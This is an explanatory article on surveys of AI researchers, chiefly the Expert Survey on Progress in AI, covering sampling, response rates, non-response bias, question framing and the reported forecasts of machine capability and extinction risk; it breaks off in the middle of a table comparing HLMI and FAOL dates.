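# Surveys of AI researchers: what they measure, how reliable they are and how they inform debate

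## What are surveys of AI researchers, and what do they ask?

Surveys of AI researchers are questionnaires in which people who study or build artificial intelligence give their expectations and opinions about the field. Most questions are about when machines will match people at various kinds of work, how good or bad the results will be, and what researchers and governments should do in the meantime. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

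No tested theory allows anyone to calculate when a machine will be able to do a surgeon's job, so people who need an estimate ask AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has developed so far. But they caution that the researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect how a technology develops.

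### From a 1972 poll to a standing panel

AI researchers have been surveyed for about fifty years. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years would pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", and the most common answer was "more than 50". He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would end up taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". When such machines will arrive and how dangerous they will be have been the main subjects of these surveys ever since. Michie's own account of his poll is very short, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats nearly all of it.

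The polls of the 2000s took place at conferences. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, participants voted with wireless handsets. Of the 123 who voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2009, Baum and two colleagues gave a paper questionnaire to participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. As a group, the 21 who replied gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and a 50% chance that one would do Nobel-level research by 2045. The difference from the Dartmouth results is probably largely due to who attended, since people at an AGI conference tend to think AGI is worth working on.

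Müller and Bostrom tried to get around this in 2012 and 2013 by surveying four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. They also worried that terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", which belonged to particular camps, might put other researchers off. They therefore used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human was, but eventually agreed to answer.

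When ESPAI began in 2016, Grace and her collaborators chose participants by publication record, writing to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Most new work in the field appears at conferences rather than in journals. Outsiders can check this selection rule more easily than a judgment about who counts as an expert. The survey kept the term HLMI but raised the threshold from most professions to every task, so its dates are not directly comparable with those from Müller and Bostrom.

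In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. To the team's knowledge, nobody had previously asked the same respondents for a second forecast of AI progress. However, the team also reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out. These changes limit what anyone can learn by comparing the results with those from 2016. AI Impacts kept almost all the original wording when it reran the survey in 2022.

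Other projects have different aims. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, where they stood on disputed questions in their field and where they thought their colleagues stood. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about the technology's risks and benefits. Grace compares that study with her own in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of ESPAI's method. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month, LEAP puts new questions to top-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. It compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

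| Survey | Year fielded | Population | Respondents | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 | Years until adult-level machine intelligence; risk of takeover |
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Participants in an AGI conference | 21 | Dates for three milestones |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012/13 | Participants in AI theory and AGI conferences, Greek AI association, most-cited authors | 170 | Date of HLMI (most professions), superintelligence, long-run impact |
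| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | Dates for tasks, occupations and HLMI (every task); impact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Researchers presenting at NeurIPS and ICML | 296 | Dates for milestones and HLMI (reworded); impact |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Researchers in natural language processing | 327 | Disputed questions in the field; guesses at colleagues' views |
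| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | As in 2016 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | As in 2022, with new questions on specific risks |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | As in 2023 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Published 2025 | AI researchers | Over 4,000 | Attitudes to risks and benefits |
| LEAP | From 2025, monthly | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Standing panel | Forecasts of AI progress and its effects |

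AI Impacts collected answers for the latest ESPAI in December 2024 and released them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Two press accounts, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in Hungary and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* in the Czech Republic, date the release to September 2026. The answers were thus about 21 months old when they were published, a long delay in such a fast-moving field.

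Surveys also differ in whom they count as respondents. ESPAI 2023 counted all 2,778 people who answered at least one question. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to the 2024 survey, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Both figures are below 2,778, so it is puzzling that AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest conducted at the time.

### What a respondent to ESPAI 2023 sees

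Take a researcher who published a paper in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, or the journal JMLR. AI Impacts looked for the email address of every such author and found 20,066 of them, 92% of the total, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023 our researcher receives an invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress". It makes no mention of risk, because the team did not want people to decide whether to take part on the strength of their opinions about risk. It promises $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The team had tried this out beforehand on about 2,000 authors, half with an offer of money and half without, and after comparing the response rates it decided to pay everyone. (About 15% of those with working addresses replied.)

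The survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents can get different questions. At each stage, the software randomly picks one of several questions, or one of several versions of a question. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts ask far more questions than one person would be willing to answer, and test whether changes in wording change the answers. It also means that many questions have answers from only a small fraction of the 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so the smaller numbers are not a sign that people skipped questions, as some critics thought. Because the questions are assigned at random, the people who answer one are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though a smaller sample gives a less precise result.

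The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two framings for all the questions about timing. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing and give the number of years until an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get the fixed-years framing and give the probability that the event will happen by each of three set years, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years from now. Both framings produce three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent.

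The researcher gives three such pairs for each of four tasks, which the software draws from a list of 39. The list includes folding laundry, assembling a LEGO set from its instructions, building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a new song that passes for the work of a particular artist, and writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. With four tasks per person, each task received around 250 estimates.

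The question that makes headlines comes in two forms. Most respondents are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues received 1,714 answers to this version.

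The other 774 respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) after some preliminary questions. They first estimated when machines would be able to take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they estimated the date of FAOL, the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", with the same test of better and cheaper work. In the 2023 answers, the two milestones were about seventy years apart, although one would expect them to be close together because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

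Some questions are about past progress. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest and say whether it progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first. Respondents are reporting experience here rather than forecasting, but their answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as progress.

For most questions about consequences, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. Nearly everyone is asked to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. AI Impacts counted 2,704 answers to this question. Smaller groups judge whether AI that does its own research would set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of technological progress. About half rate how much concern eleven scenarios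 deserve over the next thirty years, including deepfakes, engineered viruses and the use of AI by authoritarian rulers. Others read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system pursuing a goal slightly different from ours may do great harm, then say how important, hard and worthwhile to work on the problem is. Other questions cover how much priority society should give to AI safety research and what pace of progress over the next five years would make the respondent most optimistic.

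Near the end, the extinction-or-disempowerment question asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions: a general one, one that names human inability to control AI systems as the cause, or one that sets a limit of a hundred years. The survey ends with questions about the respondent's background, and 95% of those who answered any question reached this part.

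### Median, mean and the "50% year"

Reports of these surveys usually summarise hundreds of answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. The two can be far apart when a few people give extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2040 while the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be at most 28 years earlier than the median but centuries later, and a few very late answers raised the mean.

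In 2023, the median answer to the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. One journalist may therefore write that researchers put the risk at 16% and another that they put it at 5%, both correctly and from the same table.

Medians have an oddity of their own, which the question about five outcomes brings out:

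| Long-run impact of HLMI (ESPAI 2023) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, as probabilities for a complete set of outcomes should, but the medians add up to only 75%. This is not an error, because the median respondent for one outcome is generally not the median respondent for the next. The column of medians therefore does not describe any one respondent's view of the future.

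The "50% year" is the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. A person whose 50% year for HLMI is 2047 thinks it equally likely to arrive before that date or after it (or never), which is not the same as predicting that it will arrive in 2047. For a group, the phrase can mean different things. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the median of the years that individuals named. ESPAI 2023's 2047 comes from an aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That figure therefore does not show that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047. The same average curve reached 10% by 2027, a figure that gets less attention but may matter more to someone preparing for an early arrival.

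### Four kinds of question

ESPAI and its relatives mix questions that a reader has to judge by different standards.

Some questions call for forecasts that someone can later check. The clearest examples are the forecasts of when machines will be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry. If a respondent gave a task a 50% chance within ten years, neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong, so checking accuracy requires many forecasts. Roughly half of the things given even odds should have happened by the date in question. The definition of "feasible" adds a difficulty, because a laboratory may be able to do a task but never try, and whoever scores the forecast then has to judge whether it could have succeeded. Forecasts of HLMI and FAOL can also be checked in principle, but their 50% years in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116, and few respondents are likely to live to see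 the second.

Other questions ask for probabilities that nobody may ever be able to check. If AI did cause human extinction, no one would be left to check the answers. If it did not, the general version of the question would stay open because it sets no date. The version with a hundred-year limit closes in 2123, but human survival until then would not refute an estimate of 5%, which implies a 95% chance of survival. Readers can still test whether the answers are consistent. The risk from loss of control, for instance, is part of the total risk from AI, so it cannot be larger. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the two groups' answers were inconsistent with each other.

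Other questions ask about values or priorities. Respondents who say that society should put more effort into safety research, or that they would feel most hopeful if AI progressed somewhat more slowly, are not making predictions. Many people argue that these views are mistaken, but no future event will settle the matter, and inaccurate forecasts on the 39 tasks would not cast doubt on whether respondents hold them.

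The last kind of question is about what colleagues believe, as in the NLP Community Metasurvey. The organisers can check these answers almost at once. If researchers guess that most of their colleagues accept a claim, but only a third of respondents to the same survey do, the guess was wrong, provided that the respondents resemble the colleagues the researchers had in mind.

Whatever the type of question, a survey answer can be right or wrong about the world, but it is also evidence of what the respondent thinks. For that evidence to be reliable, the published figure should match what respondents really think, and their views should match those of the larger population they represent. The first condition can fail when people misread a question or make up a number on the spot. For this reason, AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud what they took each question to mean as they filled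 in the survey. The second can fail even if everyone understands the questions, because people who reply may differ from those who don't. It also depends on identifying the population correctly, which for ESPAI 2023 means researchers who published at six venues, not everyone who works on AI.

Michie's 1972 poll shows that whether respondents' forecasts come true is a separate question from whether a survey accurately measures the field's opinions. Some of his respondents expected adult-level machine intelligence by 1992, and they were wrong. That error has no bearing on whether about half of the computer scientists in the field at the time really considered a machine takeover a negligible risk. To judge that, we would need to know how Michie chose his 67 respondents and how many others did not reply, but his brief account of the poll gives neither.

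## Who answers, and do they represent the field?

Unlike Michie, AI Impacts reports how it chose the people it surveyed and how many did not reply. Readers need to know both, because a few thousand replies have to represent a much larger field. The organisers' list may leave out part of the field, the people who reply may hold different views from those who don't, and some who start may skip questions or give up halfway. More respondents would not fix these problems, because if the people who reply are unusual, a larger sample only measures their opinions more precisely.

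### Who is on the list

ESPAI invites people who recently published at particular venues, so it in effect defines an AI researcher as someone who publishes there. Expanding from two venues to six let Grace and colleagues test how much the choice of venues matters. In 2023, they compared the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving were about three months apart. For FAOL, the dates were about six years apart, which is a small gap given that the whole sample's date was 93 years away.

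Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the list is still too narrow. She notes in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omits FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. Comparing the old and new venues does not address her objection, because none of the six is an ethics venue. People who study how today's systems discriminate may well rank the dangers differently from people who study how to train them. ESPAI is therefore best read as a survey of researchers who develop and analyse AI methods, a group that includes only some of the people who study AI's effects on society.

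According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey also think that it probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models. These companies publish less and less at the six venues. Someone who joined one of them in 2021 and has published nothing since would not be on the list, but might know more about the next generation of models than anyone who is.

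Researchers' answers may depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025 about whether AI systems will take over AI research, and what would happen then. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Most of the frontier company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvement. The academics were more divided, and several named obstacles that they thought would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one frontier company researcher objected to the idea of a sudden leap and expected gradual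 change.

The interviewees also offered explanations for the divide. Everyone from a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that senior staff encouraged this. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. A former company researcher thought that people inside the laboratories were more confident because they had seen earlier objections fail. Some interviewees said that firm believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and more sceptical ones noted that companies have a reason to exaggerate to please investors. The laboratories' view could come from better information, self-selection or commercial interest, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

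The interviews also cannot show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through recommendations and professional contacts. Field alone worked out the themes, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. Such a small sample can mislead. A professor from China said that people there do not believe in an intelligence explosion. Yet in ESPAI 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The two questions are different, but a reader who had only the interview might have guessed that this group expected HLMI later.

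If the interviews are accurate about the laboratories, a sample with more of their staff would probably give earlier dates. The effect on estimates of risk is harder to predict. Grace and colleagues found the same median of 5% on the extinction-or-disempowerment question in industry and academia, but "industry" covers every kind of company, and the frontier laboratories are only a small part of it.

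### Who replies

| Survey | Contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012/13 | 549 people | 170 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 people | 524 | 20% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Target population of 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
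| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 addresses | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, published 2025 | Not available | Over 4,000 | 4% |

(The 524 replies to Zhang and colleagues cover their whole survey, and only some of those people gave the 296 sets of forecasts mentioned earlier.)

ESPAI's response rate has fallen with each of the last three surveys. The 2023 figure excludes 1,607 addresses that did not work. Including them would lower it to 14%, so the rate fell in 2024, to 10%, whether or not they are counted. Dividing the 1,580 respondents who remained after screening by 19,874 gives 8%, which is not a valid response rate because the 19,874 still includes the people invited by mistake.

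ESPAI 2023's response rate of 15% was slightly better than usual for a survey of its size, judging by a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that Grace and colleagues cite. Hamilton found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. The comparison shows only that other surveys have the same problem. A low response rate biases the results if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do, and the lower the rate, the larger the error can be.

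O'Donovan's survey had about 50% more respondents than ESPAI 2023, but in AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that its method was worse in most of the ways that matter. She says that O'Donovan's team chose the population in a way outsiders cannot inspect, excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires, and does not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace runs the rival survey, so her judgment of the design should be treated with some caution. O'Donovan's 4% response rate does not depend on her judgment, though, and having 4,000 respondents does not make up for it.

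AI Impacts takes several steps to get replies from people with no special interest in the subject. It announces the survey in advance, answers researchers' questions about it, then sends the invitation and at least four reminders. In the 2023 trial of payment, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially. Reminders seem to matter just as much. When Grace tested different invitations in 2022, the response rate was 8% to 9% at first and about 17% after several reminders. About half of the eventual respondents may therefore have ignored the first email.

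The invitation was vaguely worded, but a curious recipient could still find out the survey's subject, because the 2023 emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, as well as links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages did not give much prominence to extinction. One was the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about dates.

The team also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information to record each person's gender, region, citations, type of employer and the year they began their PhD. The table shows the main differences between the two samples and what is known about how survey answers varied with each characteristic.

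| Group | Presence among respondents | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | Replied at 69% of the base rate | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
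| People with a first degree from Asia | Replied at 84% of the base rate | Expected HLMI 11 years earlier; median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The base rate is the response rate among everyone invited. Women make up about a tenth of the field, so raising them to their proper share would change the sample by a few percentage points and the results by less. Raising the share of people with Asian degrees would make the forecast dates earlier and the risk estimates higher, the opposite of what critics expect.

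Mitchell guessed correctly that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. She ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference to the answers, which is true if one measures seniority by citations. But among people with at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

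The team could use researchers' web pages to check whether respondents and non-respondents had similar employers and citation counts. But those pages seldom give the researcher's estimate of the probability of human extinction, so the team could not check whether the two groups differed on the point that matters most.

### Who stops before the end

People dropping out halfway is less of a worry, at least for 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. The question skipped most often asked how many years it would take before the job of AI researcher could be automated, and 90% still answered it. Respondents had to answer the question about five long-run outcomes before the software let them continue.

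AI Impacts considers a worst case for the extinction-or-disempowerment question. If the 5% who left the survey early were the least worried people in the sample, and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the question were the next least worried, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median.

The 2022 survey is less secure because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished. 559 respondents answered the question about five outcomes, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share was 38% in 2023, but the missing answers from 2022 could account for the whole fall. If all 179 people who didn't answer the question had given a figure below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%. Nothing suggests that they all would have, and opinion may really have shifted.

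Other people open the survey but leave without answering anything. In 2023, 492 people did this, about 15% of all who opened it. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%. They are very unlikely to all hold that view, since many of them probably left just because they were busy.

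### Were worried researchers more likely to reply?

The most serious objection is that some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to bring doom. Refusals like his can distort a survey, because his reason for declining is probably related to how he would have answered. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected just as strongly to the questions about extinction, but only after he had taken part, so his regret does not affect the sample.

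It is hard to say how many people behave like Dietterich. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could explain why, and twelve of the nearly 20,000 people invited did so. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down, although they also gave other reasons. Grace allows that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents but doubts that the true figure is so high, and twelve responses are too few to settle the matter.

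Some critics also suspect the organisers attract sympathetic respondents. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to see AI as a threat to human survival. Grace says she has little reason to please funders, because money for this work has been easy to find. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then reintroduce it to please a donor.

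Grace also has some evidence about whether the logos on an invitation affect who responds. In 2022 she sent out invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. All the combinations got similar response rates. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and sent it to small batches of people. A MIRI logo could also attract some researchers and put off an equal number of others, which would change the opinions in the sample without changing the response rate.

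Grace's best argument comes from a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. She accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to reply, but argues that they cannot make up much more of the sample than this. If everyone in that 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and all of them were removed from the sample, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have done so.

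She then looks only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", who at most remembered it coming up in a few conversations. Their median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%, so extra replies from interested people would push the averages up. But those replies don't explain the 5% median, because it stays the same when they are excluded.

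This rules out the idea that activists produced the result, but it does not show that the sample contains enough sceptics. A researcher who thinks that questions about the future of AI are a waste of time, and who puts the chance of extinction near zero, might delete the email within seconds. Because he has never given the subject much thought, he would belong to the group that Grace uses as her check, but his answer would be missing from it, and excluding the enthusiasts would not correct for that.

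### How much bias would it take?

Nobody knows how many such people there are, but it is possible to work out how many there would have to be. The calculation that follows is this article's own. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Call these people concerned. Suppose that concerned researchers reply *r* times as often as others, and let *p* be the true share of concerned researchers among everyone invited. Replies from the two groups then arrive in the ratio *rp* to 1 − *p*, so the concerned share of replies is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.58 and solving for *p* gives

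*p* = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42*r*).

The last two columns of the table show the response rates that each value of *r* would require if the overall rate is 15%.

| How many times as often concerned researchers reply (*r*) | True share of concerned researchers (*p*) | Response rate of concerned researchers | Response rate of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% | 11% |
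| 4.1 | 25% | 35% | 8% |
| 12.4 | 10% | 87% | 7% |

The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is not safe, because a small difference in response rates could account for the majority in the survey. If 17% of the researchers who hold that view replied and 13% of the others did, the true share is only half. Differences of this size do occur in ESPAI, where, judging by the lookup figures, men replied about one and a half times as often as women. The same doubt applies to the claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance, since that means only that half or more of the group gave 5% or more.

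A true share as low as a quarter is much less plausible. More than a third of concerned researchers would have had to reply, but only one in twelve of the others, even though the invitation did not mention risk and offered everyone the same $50. For the true share to be a tenth, 87% of concerned researchers would have had to reply, a rate that hardly any survey achieves with any group. Whatever the value of *r*, the true share cannot be below about 8%, because about 1,560 of the 18,459 people who could have received the invitation gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who did not reply disagreed with them, the view would not be confined to a few eccentrics. Grace publishes such guesses, however rough, mainly because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and non-response bias could not make that claim true.

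The same reasoning applies to other results. If a share *s* of respondents holds a view, the true share could be as low as half if people with that view replied *s* / (1 − *s*) times as often as the rest. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought that the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. They would have had to reply about six times as often as the others for the true share to be half. The 70% who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority would have had to reply 2.3 times as often. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. That majority would disappear if people with this view were only about 4% more likely to reply, for example if 10.4% of them replied and 10% of the others did.

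The response rate limits how far the replies can differ from the views of the whole population. At a rate of 4%, like O'Donovan's, a survey could find that 58% of respondents were concerned even if only a tenth of the population were. This would happen if 23% of the concerned people replied and 2% of the others did, which is plausible. At ESPAI's higher response rate, the same result would require 87% of the concerned people to reply, which is far-fetched.

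The bias could also run the other way. If concerned researchers were 0.7 times as likely as others to reply, perhaps because the most worried were too busy with safety work, the true share would be 66%. Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

### An audience that chose itself

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to a lecture because of its subject. About 180 people attended the public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. It was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people who completed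 both questionnaires. Only eight of these were faculty or academic researchers. About half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired.

Kestin and Soares adapted one of their questions from ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the original question in ESPAI 2023. Self-selection is one possible reason for the gap, but the surveys also differed in other ways. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which may have raised the estimates. They also offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and more than two years had passed since ESPAI 2023.

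Another of their questions allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed. The audience's mean estimate of the risk was also 34 percentage points above that of the AI researchers before the lecture, and the hour of talk and discussion raised it by about 6 points.

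## How much does the wording change the answers?

Differences in wording may explain some of the gap between the Harvard audience's risk estimates and those of the AI researchers in ESPAI 2023, but nobody can now say how much. To measure the effect of wording alone, a survey has to randomly assign respondents in the same sample to different versions of a question.

ESPAI has varied the wording of its questions since 2016, and some of the effects are large. In 2023, changing how the survey asked for a date moved the answer by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

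### Asking for a year or for a probability

A person with a settled view should give equivalent answers whether the question asks for years (the fixed-probabilities framing) or for probabilities (the fixed-years framing). For example, someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, or "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years.

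Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities half of the sample put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-years half put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not a fluke of one sample.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 answers as respondents had typed them, before anyone fitted curves to them. These are the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

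| Median answer, ESPAI 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median researcher in one group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. In the other group, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier. The effect on FAOL looks smaller at the one point where the medians can be compared, since one group reached 10% at 40 years and the other at 50.

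The cause is unclear. One possibility is that a sceptic can write 0% three times in the fixed-years framing, but in the other framing has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, even if he doubts that it will ever arrive. Some respondents evidently struggled with this, because the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years, which must reflect a few enormous answers. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years may also assume that this is the period that matters and spread their probabilities across it. If so, a version with 5, 10 and 20 years would produce earlier forecasts, which would be easy to test.

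Wording affects comparisons between surveys less, because each ESPAI used both framings. The two framings combined gave 37 years in 2022, and even the longer of the two figures for 2023 was only 34 years.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger and has appeared in all four surveys. The 2024 dates below come from Portfolio, and the earlier ones come from Grace and colleagues.

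| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
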